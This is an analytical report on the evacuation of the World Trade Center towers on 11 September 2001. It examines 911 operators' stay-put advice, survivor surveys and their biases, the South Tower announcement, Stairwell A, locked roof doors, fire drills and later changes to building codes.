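The operators had a uniform script and most of them kept to it, although Norman Siegel, a lawyer for victims' families, complained that they had none. The problem was that it gave the same answer to callers above and below the fire. Rosenzweig's defence of it concerns people above a fire, but the groups on floors 64, 73 and 83 were all below. A rule telling callers to walk down if the stairs were clear would have suited them, even without news from the scene. In ordinary fires, though, such a rule could send people into smoke or crowd the stairs needlessly.

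Better information would have helped operators even under the old rule. An operator who knew which floors had been hit could have answered the question from floor 83. The 9/11 Commission thought people above the impact in the South Tower may not have tried to go down because operators told them to stay and did not know that rooftop rescue had been ruled out.

Neither improvement would have helped much unless someone could change the advice for everyone. The Commission's staff found no protocol for sending updated evacuation guidance to the operators. The chiefs had abandoned the stay-put rule within about ten minutes, but operators kept repeating it for most of the next hour and a half. Even if one operator broke the script to help a caller, the next caller might reach someone who kept to it. The lack of a protocol seems the most serious of the failures, because a rule that is right for most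 fires does little harm if the people in charge can suspend it. Operators in London had a similar problem during the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

An automated system following the same rule would not have made exceptions out of worry for a caller, as some operators did. But a single change to its instructions could have altered the advice every later caller received.

It is uncertain how many lives depended on the operators' advice. Michael Bloomberg, the mayor when the recordings came out, argued that scrutinising the operators was unfair because nearly all the trapped callers would have died anyway. He was right about callers above floor 91 of the North Tower, where no stairs remained. But his claim was too broad for callers in the South Tower, where stairwell A was passable for a time, and for callers below the fires.

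### Changes since 2001

The 9/11 Commission recommended making 911 operators part of the emergency response team and involving them in giving the public up-to-date information. It also suggested that large incidents have a field intelligence unit to combine information from all the emergency services, including the operators.

Bloomberg's administration then set out to rebuild the city's call system. According to City Limits in the early 2010s, it planned to put police, fire and ambulance dispatchers together in one centre in Brooklyn, build a backup in the Bronx and move everyone to a single dispatch system. In May 2009 the city also introduced "unified call taking", under which the police operator asks all the questions and sends the answers electronically to the fire dispatchers. A caller like Clark should no longer have to repeat the same information to each new person.

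The fire department credited the change with faster response times. Critics said the department's figures left out the time callers spent on the phone before dispatchers received their details. Operators who were new to fire calls made mistakes with addresses, so the city had fire dispatchers listen in. When the City Limits article appeared, some staff had not yet moved to Brooklyn and the Bronx centre was still under construction.

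These reforms mostly get information from callers to fire crews faster. The Commission had also asked for information to go from commanders to callers. Putting the dispatchers in one building makes that easier, since a chief's order has to reach fewer rooms, but someone at the scene still has to send it.

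## Who ignored the instructions, and did that save them?

Most people who escaped the towers never asked an operator or the police desk what to do, and only about one survivor in six used a telephone before leaving their floor. People mostly made their decisions with whoever was nearby, and many in the South Tower left despite the loudspeaker instructions. Whether this shows that people should trust themselves and leave depends on whom researchers were able to ask.

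### The survivors who answered

The firmest numbers come from the telephone survey by Averill and colleagues. They drew 13,000 names at random from each tower's list of Port Authority badge holders, which had slightly over 50,000 names. The lists had no telephone numbers and included many people who had changed jobs or were not at work that day. Interviewers completed 803 interviews of about 20 minutes, 363 of them with people who had been in the South Tower. A percentage for one tower can be off by up to five points through chance alone. Bias may add more error, because the response rate was 22.6 percent overall and only 12.9 percent on floors 76 to 91 of the North Tower. The investigators gave answers from those floors extra weight, but nobody knows whether the people who refused or could not be found had behaved differently.

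The same team interviewed about 225 people face to face, for roughly two hours each. Interviewees first told their whole story without interruption, then went through it again with the interviewer, filling in a table of what they had noticed at each step, what they did and why. The team sought out people with unusual experiences, such as wardens, people with disabilities and those who had been near the impact floors. The interviews therefore help explain why people made their decisions, but they are a poor guide to how common each decision was.

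Researchers at the University of Greenwich carried out two studies. *Collection and Analysis of Human Behaviour Data appearing in the mass media* (Galea and Blake, 2004) draws on published accounts of 260 people, many of them printed within days of the attacks. Journalists favour dramatic stories, and three-quarters of the South Tower people in the collection had started on floor 78 or above. For a later project, the High-rise Evacuation Evaluation Database (HEED), researchers interviewed survivors directly. *The UK WTC 9/11 evacuation study* (Galea, Hulse and colleagues, 2011) describes how they sent 3,064 invitations through New York City's health department, had a response rate of 9.3 percent and completed 271 interviews. They asked people to rate the risk they had felt at up to four moments that morning, on a scale of one to seven. After pilot interviews, they divided an escape into seven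 phases, including "evacuation interruption", when people chose to break off their escape, for example after the South Tower announcements.

Kuligowski (2011) analysed 245 of the HEED transcripts for a doctoral dissertation, *Terror Defeated*, to work out how people had interpreted what was happening. Kuligowski and Dennis Mileti, who sat on the dissertation committee, had both co-written the federal study with Averill, so agreement between the two works is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent researchers.

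*The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011), by a team at Columbia University, has the largest sample, with 95-item questionnaires from 1,444 evacuees. It was a convenience sample, and people who took fire safety seriously were apparently more likely to respond. Of the respondents, 17 percent belonged to their company's fire safety team, while in the telephone survey only 7 percent had any formal responsibility for the building or special knowledge of it.

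### Why leaving took several minutes

Averill and colleagues used the telephone survey to model delay, meaning the minutes between first noticing that something was wrong and setting off. They considered six influences. One was environmental cues, which are smoke, noise, damage and anything else a person perceives directly as a sign of danger. The others were the person's floor, information they received without asking, the risk they perceived, information they went looking for, and preparations such as making calls or collecting belongings. For each tower they estimated an equation of this form:

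delay = b1 × cues + b2 × floor + b3 × information received + b4 × perceived risk + b5 × information sought + b6 × preparation + error

Each b measures how much one influence changes the delay when the others stay the same. Similar equations predicted preparation, information seeking and perceived risk, each from the factors that come earlier in the sequence. The equation for delay accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the North Tower and 56 percent in the South. These figures are high for a study of human behaviour, partly because the strongest influence was preparation, and people who do things before leaving will leave later. The order of the influences was an assumption taken from earlier research on evacuations, and it may sometimes be reversed, since someone who has already decided to go may look for information because of that decision.

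The main pattern was the same in both towers. People who noticed signs of danger, or were on high floors, looked for information and then got ready to leave, which took time. In the South Tower, perceived risk also played a part, presumably because the building had not yet been hit and people had to judge whether the fire next door affected them.

Signs of danger made people slower on average. When people hear a loud bang in an office, they talk to others and look for information before deciding whether to leave, which researchers call milling. Three-quarters of the South Tower's survivors talked to others before setting off, and 57 percent gathered personal belongings. Of those who looked for information, 39 percent failed to find it.

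Perceived risk had no direct effect on how long people delayed leaving in either tower. Most South Tower survivors left their floors without believing their lives were in danger. Only 29 percent believed it when they first became aware of the event, and 42 percent did by the time they left. After a colleague mentioned a fire in the other building and recommended leaving, one person on a floor in the 100s packed up and planned to go to the gym and come back.

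Kuligowski explains such cases by the meaning people gave to what they saw and heard. In this account, people first decide whether there is a threat, and then whether it puts anyone at risk. Those who are unsure look for confirmation or carry on working, while those who see a risk prepare, help others or leave. Their conclusions depend on the cues and on their past experience, training and responsibility for others. A survivor on a floor in the 60s of the North Tower had felt safe because of documentaries about the building. When a fax failed to go through after the impact, the survivor went back to the machine to try again.

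Galea and Blake found that people took an average of three actions before leaving, and that 72 percent of these actions involved communicating or seeking information. They concluded that better information would shorten the delay. But in the federal model, people in both towers who received information without asking for it left later. The content of the information must matter. Of the 77 South Tower survivors who received such information, 35 percent said it included an instruction to stay and 26 percent an instruction to leave.

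Few people had a clear rule to follow or break. Two-thirds of survivors had taken part in a fire drill during the previous year. Nearly all of these had learned where the nearest stairwell was, but 82 percent had not gone into it. City law barred employers and building managers from requiring people to enter the stairs in a drill. About 70 percent of survivors said they knew the evacuation procedure, but they described it differently. Some said to wait in the hallway, some to walk down a few flights, and others to meet outside for a head count. In the Columbia survey, only 20 percent knew what to do when the alarm sounded. Many people who left at once were therefore not defying the stay-put rule, because they had never properly learned it.

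### Reasons for going back and for carrying on

The survivors Averill and colleagues interviewed in person gave a wide range of reasons for following or ignoring the first announcement's advice to return to their offices.

Some of the people who ignored the instructions had better evidence than the person giving them. When telephone interviewers asked South Tower survivors for the single reason they left, 26 percent said it was what they had seen of the North Tower. Another 21 percent said someone had told them to go, 17 percent were afraid or felt in danger, and 11 percent left because friends or colleagues did. Six percent mentioned the 1993 bombing and thought this was another bomb.

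Some distrust of the announcements also dated from the 1993 bombing. One survivor from a floor in the 40s was on the stairs when the announcement came and was angry to hear it. In 1993 this person had left with a group that had no idea where it was going, and had learned "to not trust the Port Authority's announcements". They said they might have stayed without that experience. They had a bad leg and bronchitis, and a stranger helped them down to floor 40, where they found a lift.

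About 16 percent of the South Tower's survivors had been through the 1993 bombing. Most of those who remembered their decision had waited before leaving that day, and a quarter thought they had decided wrongly, compared with 5 percent in the North Tower. So some people in the South Tower had reason to act differently in 2001. But people drew different lessons from the bombing, which was also why the North Tower survivor who stayed near their desk in 2001 was hoping for instructions.

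Others ignored the loudspeakers because of the people around them. A warden on a floor in the 60s told staff to disregard the message and leave. One person on the stairs near floor 78 kept walking so as not to hold up the people behind. Around floor 20, a survivor from a floor in the 70s shouted to others to keep going down and afterwards admitted, "I intentionally lied to people." The survivor's motive was partly selfish, since anyone turning back would have slowed the stairs.

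These people ignored the loudspeaker, but several of them were deferring to someone else when they did. Of 208 people from the two towers interviewed face to face, 86 mentioned being told to leave, and most of them left when told, whether by a boss or a colleague. Only one reported telling a superior to leave, and the superior took no notice. The investigators warn that these counts do not represent the whole building. Still, Galea and Blake found a similar pattern in press accounts, where line managers led the vast majority of groups whose leader was known and nobody appeared to have disobeyed a warden.

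Those who followed the instructions also had reasons. Someone on a floor in the 70s stayed with their boss because going outside seemed more dangerous, and went from phone to phone reassuring callers' families. A woman on a floor in the 60s returned to her desk after the announcement and rang her mother and her spouse. She prepared to leave when two colleagues came in and told her people were jumping from the North Tower.

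At least one person left the building by chance. After hearing the message on the stairs, a survivor from a floor in the teens stepped out at floor 9 to take the lift back up. They were busy talking and did not realise the lift was going down until it moved. They then left the building. Another person heard the message at floor 25 and then an alarm, which they took as a reason "to leave the building even quicker".

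The announcement did lead people to leave the stairs. Among South Tower survivors who left a stairwell partway down, 32 percent gave it as the reason, and another 10 percent said building or security staff had told them to leave. These figures exclude people who died.

Some people stayed inside out of duty. Eight of 66 South Tower interviewees were still there when the second aircraft hit, and five of the eight were wardens or senior staff. The other three had decided to leave more than once, but announcements, ringing phones and the wish to collect belongings delayed them. A warden from a floor in the 50s had started down the stairs, thought "Why am I running?", remembered the job and took a lift back up to check the floor. The warden was still answering calls there when the aircraft struck. In the press accounts, most of the seven official fire wardens died, but only one of the six informal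 wardens did. Newspapers had more reason to write about wardens who died at their posts than about those who got home, so the true proportion of wardens who died was probably much lower.

### The rule against lifts

Many people in the South Tower also ignored their repeated training not to use lifts in a fire. Sixteen percent of survivors used one for at least part of the way down, not counting those who rode up from the basement.

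| Starting floor, South Tower | Survivors who used a lift |
|---|---|
| Lower third | 12 percent |
| Middle third | 15 percent |
| Upper third | 33 percent |

Averill and colleagues caution that the last figure may be too high, because people who took the stairs from the top floors were more likely to be caught by the second aircraft. Lifts would be most useful to people with impaired mobility, but only 19 percent of them used one, slightly more than among other people. One survivor who had not been there in 1993 chose the lift because they knew that walking down had taken over an hour that time.

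The investigators estimate that leaving early and using lifts saved roughly 3,000 lives in the South Tower. They assumed that nobody had started to leave before the second impact, that no lift had worked, and that people would then have left at the same rate as in the North Tower. More than 3,000 people would still have been inside when the building fell, over 2,000 of them trapped above floor 78. Unless that total already leaves out the 630 or so who did die, the number saved was nearer 2,400. The estimate also doesn't show how many lives people saved by disobeying the announcement, because it includes the many who left before they heard it.

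Galea and Blake are more cautious about lifts. Just over a quarter of the South Tower escapes in their collection involved a lift before the second impact, and they think this probably also made the stairs less crowded. But they found that waiting for a lift delayed a significant number of people, some of whom died as a result. The sky lobby on floor 78, where people from the top floors changed lifts, was an especially dangerous place to wait.

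On balance the lifts clearly helped, but only because the South Tower was still undamaged.

### The people nobody could interview

Between 86 and 91 percent of the South Tower's survivors set off before the second aircraft hit, depending on which question is used. The lower figure counts those who reported a delay of less than 16 minutes, and the higher one counts those who said they had started before the impact. Averill and colleagues also calculated that about 75 percent of the people who had been above floor 78 got below it in time.

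The first of these figures counts only survivors, so it cannot show whether ignoring the loudspeakers saved people. This is survivorship bias, which arises when only those who lived can be asked what they did. If everyone on the top floors who obeyed had died, a survey of survivors from those floors would find that all of them had left, whether everyone who left had lived or many of them had died too.

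The delay times show the bias. In the North Tower, survivors from floors 77 to 91 took an average of 7.4 minutes to set off, longer than people on lower floors. In the South Tower, people higher up appear to have set off sooner than those lower down.

| Starting floors | North Tower, average delay | South Tower, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 42 | 5.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 43 to 76 | 4.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
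| 77 and above | 7.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

People near the top of the South Tower may have started leaving sooner because many could see the fire in the North Tower. But most people who were slow to leave those floors died, which would lower the survivors' average delay even if seeing the fire had made no difference. The investigators left these floors out of their comparisons because of this bias. The bias probably also explains why Galea and Blake, most of whose South Tower accounts came from the upper floors, found that people in that tower had reacted faster than those in the North Tower despite the announcement. They suggested that this speed may have reduced the number of deaths. That is possible, but some of the apparent speed arose because slower people died and left no accounts.

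A fair test would compare, for each part of the building, the death rates of people who obeyed the message and people who ignored it. Researchers know something about the survivors in each group but very little about the dead. Some people who obeyed survived, such as Stanley Praimnath, who went back up to floor 81, and many who had left their desks were still caught by the second impact. Of the 18 people known to have escaped from floor 78 or above after that impact, 12 had been on their way down from higher floors when it happened, but others beside them in the sky lobby died.

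Roughly 2,500 people had their lives at stake in the decision, if three-quarters of those who started at or above floor 78 of the South Tower got below it in time. About 630 people who had been in the tower died, and 11 of them were known to be below floor 78. The other 619 would then be the quarter who did not get down in time. Dividing 619 by 0.25 gives about 2,500, of whom some 1,900 got down.

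The telephone survey gives a partial check. People from floors 76 to 110 made up a quarter of its completed interviews from the South Tower badge list. A quarter of the tower's 7,940 survivors is about 2,000, and adding the 619 dead gives about 2,600. The two results are consistent but not fully independent, because the 75 percent probably also draws on the survey.

Around 6,000 people started below floor 78, and 11 of them are known to have died. Their chance of dying was about one in 500, compared with about one in four for people who started higher up. For most people in the building, ignoring the announcement made almost no difference to survival. People on floor 40 who went back to their desks still had 56 minutes to walk out after the second aircraft hit, and nearly all of them did. Their escape depended on the tower standing that long and being less than half full.

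The figure of 619 also has a weakness, because the investigators usually placed victims on the floor where their employer had its offices unless they had evidence otherwise. It therefore counts someone who never left a desk on floor 95 the same as someone who reached the lobby and was sent back up.

### Three minutes or thirteen

The harm the announcement could have done above floor 78 depends on when the speaker made it, which is disputed. If it came at 9:00, as Averill and colleagues believe, people had three minutes left before the second plane hit. If it came at 8:49, as the 9/11 Commission reported, they had 13 or 14.

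The federal investigators measured speeds on the stairs only for the North Tower, because so many people in the South Tower had used both stairs and lifts. The typical North Tower survivor covered 1.2 floors a minute, including stops and queues. A quarter managed less than 0.9 and a quarter more than 1.5. Galea and Blake used press accounts to estimate 2.1 to 3.0 floors a minute for the South Tower. Their data are poorer, but their speeds suit the question better because they come largely from people who left before the second impact, when the stairs were in better condition. The table below shows the highest floor from which someone who set off at once could have got below floor 78 at each speed.

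| Speed on the stairs | With 3 minutes | With 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 floors a minute (slow quarter, North Tower) | Floor 79 | Floor 88 |
| 1.2 (median, North Tower) | Floor 80 | Floor 92 |
| 1.5 (fast quarter, North Tower) | Floor 81 | Floor 96 |
| 2.1 (lower estimate, South Tower) | Floor 83 | Floor 104 |
| 3.0 (higher estimate, South Tower) | Floor 86 | Any floor |

A person at a desk on floor 95 at 9:00 could not have walked to safety, whatever instructions they heard. Most of those who did escape from the upper floors by stairs must have been well on their way down by then. They had left before the announcement was made, so they were saved by setting off early and not by ignoring it.

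Even a late announcement could have killed people who were closer to safety, such as those in the sky lobby wondering whether to go back. In three minutes they could have walked down a few flights, and someone lower down could have taken a lift back up into the impact zone.

If the speaker made the announcement at 8:49, it could have influenced nearly everyone who died. Almost all of them would have had time to get out by the stairs, at least at the South Tower speeds, and the 1,900 who got down would include many who heard the advice and rejected it. Ignoring it would then have saved many lives.

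But some of the dead in the South Tower would probably have stayed too long even without the announcement. In the upper part of the North Tower, where people had felt the crash and hardly anyone heard an announcement, about a quarter of survivors took ten minutes or more to leave their floors. The same delay in the South Tower would have left people about six minutes, not enough to walk down from above floor 96 even at the fastest speed in the table. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the North Tower had to deal with debris and injured colleagues, and people in the South Tower had working lifts.

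It is also unclear from the survey how many people heard the message. Averill and colleagues give the figure as 54 percent, but they are inconsistent about what it is a percentage of. In one place it is a share of all the South Tower's occupants, and they infer that the great majority of those still inside at 9:00 heard the announcement. Elsewhere it appears in a passage about the 21 percent, a group of 77 people, who had received information without looking for it. If it is a share of that group, it represents about 42 people, or one in nine of those interviewed. A number that low would fit the later time, when few survivors were still on their floors, but would also mean there is much less evidence of how far the message reached.

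Nobody can now establish how many of the 619 heard the announcement, or how many of those who did would otherwise have left, so the deaths it caused could be a small part of that number or most of it. The investigators interviewed six relatives who had spoken by phone to people inside the towers. One was on the phone with someone on a floor in the 90s of the South Tower, who kept describing the people falling from the North Tower. The relative could hear a little quiet conversation in the background before the second aircraft hit.

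## How did people find their way down the stairs?

After the second aircraft hit, nearly everyone still in the South Tower had to leave by the stairs. NIST estimated that 637 people were then on floors 77 to 110. Many died immediately. The others had one usable stairwell, Stairwell A, and no one announced that it was open. Investigators know of only 18 people who escaped from those floors.

### Why Stairwell A stayed open

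The aircraft struck the south face about 23 feet east of its centre, angled slightly towards the east. The wreckage cut through the middle and east side of the tower and severed 10 of its 47 core columns. Stairwell A was well to the west, on the north side of the core. According to NIST, the length of the core and some lift machinery partly shielded the stairwell. *How the Design of the World Trade Center Claimed Lives on 9/11* (2018), by Corbett, a fire-protection engineer who advised the federal investigation, says the machinery was there because of the sky lobby on floor 78.

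The stairwell walls can't have given much protection. They were made of gypsum planks about two inches thick, which resist fire but not a heavy blow. In the North Tower, the same kind of wall disintegrated around all three stairwells.

The distance between stairwells also mattered. Corbett says they were about 70 feet apart in the North Tower and about 200 feet apart in the South. The towers had essentially the same stair layout, so the difference must come from the height of the impacts. The second aircraft hit where stairwells A and C detoured outside the core. This detour helped keep Stairwell A out of the aircraft's path, though it later confused people on the stairs.

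The stairwell was passable, but Averill and colleagues describe plasterboard on the steps, running water, smoke, and collapsed walls near the impact, where people had to crawl over or under debris. Conditions improved quickly below floor 78. Someone who had been between floors 70 and 79 described how a colleague opened the door to Stairwell A, found it pitch black and full of smoke, and turned away with the rest of the group. Debris blocked the other two stairwells, so they ran back and took Stairwell A.

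### Eighteen people

Averill and colleagues found the 18 through their own interviews and published accounts.

| Where they were when the aircraft hit | Number | Where they had been at 8:46 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor 84 | 3, one of them in a lift | Floor 84 |
| Floor 82, on the stairs | 1 | Floor 100 |
| Floor 81 | 2 | Floor 81 |
| Floor 78 | 12, one of them in a lift | Floors 78 to 103 |

One of the 12 from floor 78 died of injuries several days later, so 17 lived.

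The 9/11 Commission reported that "at least four" people came down Stairwell A from floor 81 or above, while the table lists six. The two are compatible because the Commission gave a minimum, and the federal team published a year later with more accounts to draw on. The Commission discussed the sky lobby separately and knew of at least two small groups who had walked down from there. Cauchon (2002), using about 300 interviews and complete floor plans for USA Today, had earlier put the number at about 15, and Corbett uses the same figure.

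The count of 18 people who found the way down may also be too low. Shortly before the tower fell, police officers climbing the stairs met a stream of people coming down through the floors in the 20s. The Commission thought they might have come from the impact zone or above it. This is plausible, since only 11 people who started below the impact are known to have died. If they did, others had found the route and needed only a few more minutes to get out.

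Nobody on the list was higher than floor 84 when the aircraft hit, although at least a hundred people were alive on floors 88 and 89. People in the sky lobby were at the bottom edge of the damage, so going down took them away from the fire. Those on the upper floors had to walk down towards the fire through thickening smoke, without knowing that the stairs continued below it.

### A warning on the stairs

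One small group from the upper floors started down Stairwell A but turned back when someone warned them that they were approaching a floor "in flames". According to the 9/11 Commission, they meant to climb until they could leave the stairwell for clearer air. Others joined them on the way. At floor 91 they concluded that they were trapped in the stairwell and started down again.

By then the stairwell was "pretty black". Many people passed out from the smoke, and fire had broken out in the transfer hallway on floor 82. The Commission knew of only one survivor from the group. That survivor was almost certainly the person on the federal list who started on floor 84 and climbed to 91 before getting out.

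The warning was probably sincere, and there was a serious fire below. But other people got past those floors, and those who tried early had a better chance. The person who gave the warning may have been closer to the danger than anyone on a telephone or loudspeaker, but still drew the wrong conclusion about the route.

Corbett suggests that someone at the foot of the stairs could have asked survivors how they had got down and passed the answer to the 911 operators, who could have rung back callers trapped on the upper floors to tell them. Corbett thinks this might have saved hundreds of people.

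The timing makes that unlikely. The higher of Galea and Blake's estimated descent speeds for the South Tower was three floors a minute. Even at that speed, someone who left floor 78 at 9:03 would have reached the lobby at about 9:29. A person on floor 88 who heard the news then and left at once, at the same speed, would have reached the ground at about 9:58, a minute before the tower fell. Smoke had also been building up in the stairwell all that time. The information had to come from someone still on the stairs, as Brian Clark was when he called from floor 31. It also had to be precise, but about a quarter of the South Tower's survivors could not tell interviewers which stairwell they had used.

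### Locked doors to the roof

Many people in and above the impact zone climbed the stairs, some hoping to reach the roof. Helicopters had lifted people off it in 1993, and fire drills had never included an instruction not to go up.

In practice, people could not reach the roof. The door from the stairs at floor 110 was locked on the stair side and needed an authorised badge or a key. Beyond it were two more doors, the first controlled by a card reader. That door led to a vestibule with a camera, where visitors had to show identification to staff in a control centre in the North Tower's basement, who unlocked the second door. These controls kept people away from the broadcasting equipment.

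At about 9:30 the security command centre on floor 22 of the North Tower received a "lock release" order. This would have unlocked every door in the complex controlled by the computerised security system, including those to the roofs. Staff could not carry out the order because the first impact had damaged the software. "We can't use software right now to try to release the doors," one of them told a colleague by radio at 9:35.

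The locked roof door in the South Tower probably caused few deaths, if any. Smoke covered the roofs of both towers, and the helicopter crews who stayed nearby never found conditions good enough for a rescue. An open door might have given people air for a while. The climb probably did more harm, because people spent time on it while Stairwell A was still passable. By 9:30 a number of people who had failed to reach the roof were on floor 105, and the Commission thought smoke in the stairwell had probably prevented them from coming down.

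Other locked doors mattered less. Averill and colleagues found no evidence that the failed release directly stopped anyone from getting out, since people could still leave the stairs at every fourth floor. But jammed doors delayed some people, and from inside a stairwell a jammed door looked the same as a locked one.

### Doors that looked like the end

One survivor left floor 84 immediately after the impact. The stairwell was already dark and smoky, and the glowing strips on the steps and handrails helped significantly. Several flights down, the survivor came to a closed smoke door and thought the stairs had ended. They left that stairwell and found another.

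The door was part of a transfer hallway. These hallways troubled people in undamaged parts of the towers too. Someone from a floor in the 60s of the North Tower found it "extremely disconcerting" to have to leave the staircase and walk along a corridor. Everyone stopped at the door to make sure they were doing the right thing, and they worried that it would lock behind them.

After the 1993 bombing, a committee formed by the city's building and fire commissioners found that unfamiliar changes in the route had added to the confusion. In response, the Port Authority improved the lighting and markings, but its drills still did not mention the transfer hallways or the smoke doors.

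### A flashlight and a shout

The same programme of improvements had given Clark, a fire warden, a flashlight, which the 9/11 Commission called critical to his rescue of Stanley Praimnath. The Commission did not name either man, but The Independent's *One week on, survivors tell of the twists of fate* had already told their story. Praimnath was the only survivor the Commission knew of from the heart of the impact zone. He described floor 81 as a "demolition" site where everything was broken up and the smell of jet fuel made it almost impossible to breathe. The table above includes another person who escaped from that floor.

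In the sky lobby on floor 78, at least one person shouted that everyone who could walk should go to the stairs, and that anyone able to help should help the others. As a result, at least two small groups walked down. The person improvised this instruction without knowing about the fire or the state of the stairs farther down, but it gave stunned people something to do and was the right instruction for people on that floor.

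Averill and colleagues found published accounts of at least two people who were below floor 78 when the aircraft hit and climbed to help injured or trapped colleagues. Neither got out, but several survivors credited one of them with saving their lives.

The strips were most useful where the lights had failed. In the telephone survey, 33 percent of survivors from the North Tower and 17 percent from the South Tower said the markings had helped them. The figures probably differ because the North Tower lost its lights when the South Tower fell, and because many people had left the South Tower by lift or while its stairs were still well lit.

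### Choosing a stairwell below the fire

Most survivors had started below the impact zones, where all three stairwells were usable. They chose between them in a simple way.

| Reason for choosing a stairwell | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| It was the closest | 66 percent | 63 percent |
| Followed others | 17 percent | 20 percent |
| Was told to use it | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| Other exits were blocked | 6 percent | 4 percent |

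People could give more than one reason, and the table leaves out miscellaneous answers. Only about one in ten mentioned an instruction, so guidance had much less influence on which route people took than on whether they left.

Going to the nearest stairwell is usually sensible, but not when it is full of smoke. One survivor from a floor in the 30s of the North Tower opened the stairwell door, saw smoke and quickly closed it. About ten colleagues ran back towards the office. The survivor shouted at them to look for another staircase, as they had learned in drills, but they did not listen. The survivor then walked round to another hallway, joined the crowd there and got into a clear stairwell within a few minutes.

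About a third of all survivors left a stairwell at least once on the way down. In the North Tower, 41 percent of those who did so blamed conditions such as crowding, smoke or fuel, and 33 percent said firefighters or building staff had told them to.

Some of these instructions were meant to keep people moving on the stairs. A man sent one group into an empty office on floor 18 and said he had orders to fill the vacant floors to control the flow of people. One member of the group demanded to know why, then found another stairwell and led others down it.

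Rescuers also set aside a floor in the North Tower for people who could not manage the stairs quickly. Survivors remembered it as floor 12, 18 or 20. The rescuers planned to let the able-bodied go first and bring the others down once the stairs had cleared. NIST estimated that 40 to 60 people with impaired mobility were on floor 12. Emergency workers were helping about 20 of them down just before the tower fell, and nobody knows how many of those 20 survived.

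Four strangers were carrying a wheelchair user from a floor in the 60s who had been told to stop at floor 18. They were at about floor 22 when the South Tower collapsed. At floor 18 the helpers asked whether the wheelchair user wanted to stay. The wheelchair user said no, and they kept going and got out. The holding floor would have been reasonable if the building had stood for several more hours, but it put the people least able to hurry last in the queue.

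Survivors and investigators disagree about how much firefighters climbing the stairs slowed the people coming down. In the North Tower, 63 percent of survivors said that emergency workers in the stairwells had held them up, and Corbett writes that squeezing past one another dramatically slowed both groups. But in the statistical model by Averill and colleagues, people who met firefighters or police were not significantly slower than those who did not. The investigators suggest that people stood aside and then caught up with the crowd, which was moving at only about half the speed expected in an ordinary evacuation. The model is better evidence on total time than people's impressions of being stopped, but it cannot show how much the firefighters slowed the whole crowd.

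Only 5 percent of people in each tower mentioned bad or missing signs, whereas 24 percent in the North Tower and 29 percent in the South Tower mentioned a lack of direction or information.

### At the foot of the stairs

People who came down stairwells A and C to the plaza level still had to get to the underground mall. Staff had turned off the two escalators so that people could walk down both, and sent them that way. In the mall, guards stood "like a human chain", as one survivor put it, and pointed people towards a bookshop and the street beyond. People at the bottom did not need to know anything about the building, because someone directed them at every turn.

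The guards' guidance depended on what they knew about where the danger was. One person who had come down by lift followed what seemed to be police directions out of the South Tower towards Liberty Street, away from the debris of the North Tower. The second aircraft hit as they walked out, and a piece of metal struck their arm.

When the South Tower fell, dust and debris filled the mall and the lower stairwells of the North Tower, and the lights failed. One survivor thought the dust cloud was a wall of water. Another, on the stairs near floor 8, met people running back up because they believed the floors below were collapsing. In another stairwell, rescue workers told people on the second-floor landing to climb to the fourth because the exit was blocked. About 900 occupants still had to get out. The route that had worked for more than an hour was no longer usable, so they left across the plaza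 or by West Street.

### Drills that stopped at the door

Fifty-one percent of the survivors had never been in the towers' stairwells before 11 September. The Port Authority required fire drills every six months, but they took place in the corridors. When the alarm sounded, wardens gathered people outside a stairwell, told them not to use the lifts, gave them a telephone number to call and explained that in a fire they would walk down three floors. A few staff could skip a drill to keep the business running if they attended the next one.

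The Port Authority voluntarily followed Local Law 5, the 1973 city law against making people enter the stairs. Averill and colleagues suggest that the city was worried about liability for injuries and the cost of lost working time.

The law only banned forcing people to use the stairs during drills. Managers could still have invited people to walk down a few floors, and 17 percent of the survivors who were shown a stairwell during a drill did use the stairs then. Anyone could also have explained, at almost no cost, in the corridor or in the wardens' training video, that the stairs ran sideways at some floors and that the doors there were unlocked.

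It is harder to judge how much the lack of practice mattered. Nearly everyone below the impact zones got out, so unfamiliar stairs caused most of them some delay and anxiety at worst. Above the fire in the South Tower, a person who did not know about the smoke doors could mistake one for a dead end while smoke thickened behind them.

Other cities have since gone further. In 2002 Chicago began to require two drills a year in tall buildings, and a drill may end only when everyone taking part has entered the stairwell and started to use it. Los Angeles requires one drill a year on each floor but does not require the whole building to evacuate.

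### Testing the glowing strips

Survivors' praise for the luminous markings led researchers to study them more carefully. A National Research Council of Canada (2005) fact sheet describes a three-year project to produce a guide for the Canadian government's high-rise offices. The project's manager, Guylène Proulx, had worked on both the federal study of the towers and the earlier survey of the 1993 bombing.

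The main test took place in October 2006 in a 13-storey office building in Ottawa with four identical stairwells (Proulx and Bénichou, 2010, *Evacuation Movement in Photoluminescent Stairwells*). Three had different arrangements of glowing material, and the fourth had ordinary lighting dimmed to an average of 37 lux, which is still enough to see by.

The experiment compared glowing strips with weak lamps, which is useful to a building owner preparing for a power cut but less informative about the conditions on 11 September. Nobody walked down in darkness without strips, so the experiment could not measure how much the strips help when every lamp has failed. An office drill also cannot reproduce the smoke, the debris or a door that looks like the end of the stairs.

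New York City's 2004 building code already called for luminous markings on exit routes, and commercial high-rises had to install them by 1 July 2006, three months before the Ottawa test. The NYC Department of Buildings' *Report of Materials and Equipment Acceptance Division* records the approval of one Canadian manufacturer's glowing aluminium signs under the new standards. Requiring the markings before the test was reasonable, because the strips had already helped people in the towers and kept working when the power failed.

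### What the building codes now require

Corbett's article, updated in July 2026, lists the changes in the national codes that American cities adopt.

| Problem in the towers | Requirement now | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Only three stairwells | An extra stairwell, or specially protected lifts that occupants can use | Buildings over 420 feet |
| Weak stairwell walls | Blast-resistant walls | Buildings over 420 feet |
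| Dark stairs | Luminous markings | All new high-rises |
| Stairs 44 inches wide | Stairs 56 inches wide | Only one of the two national codes |

The code that governs most new American high-rises, including those in New York City, does not require the wider stairs. The old width allowed 22 inches for each of two people walking side by side, although engineers had known for decades that average shoulders are broader.

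Corbett also argues that the towers should have had a fourth stairwell from the start, because the restaurant in the North Tower and the observation deck in the South could each hold more than 1,000 people. The city had accepted waiting areas in the restaurant instead of a fourth stairwell. New York's code allowed stairs to serve three times as many people where there were such areas, while the national codes generally allowed only twice as many.

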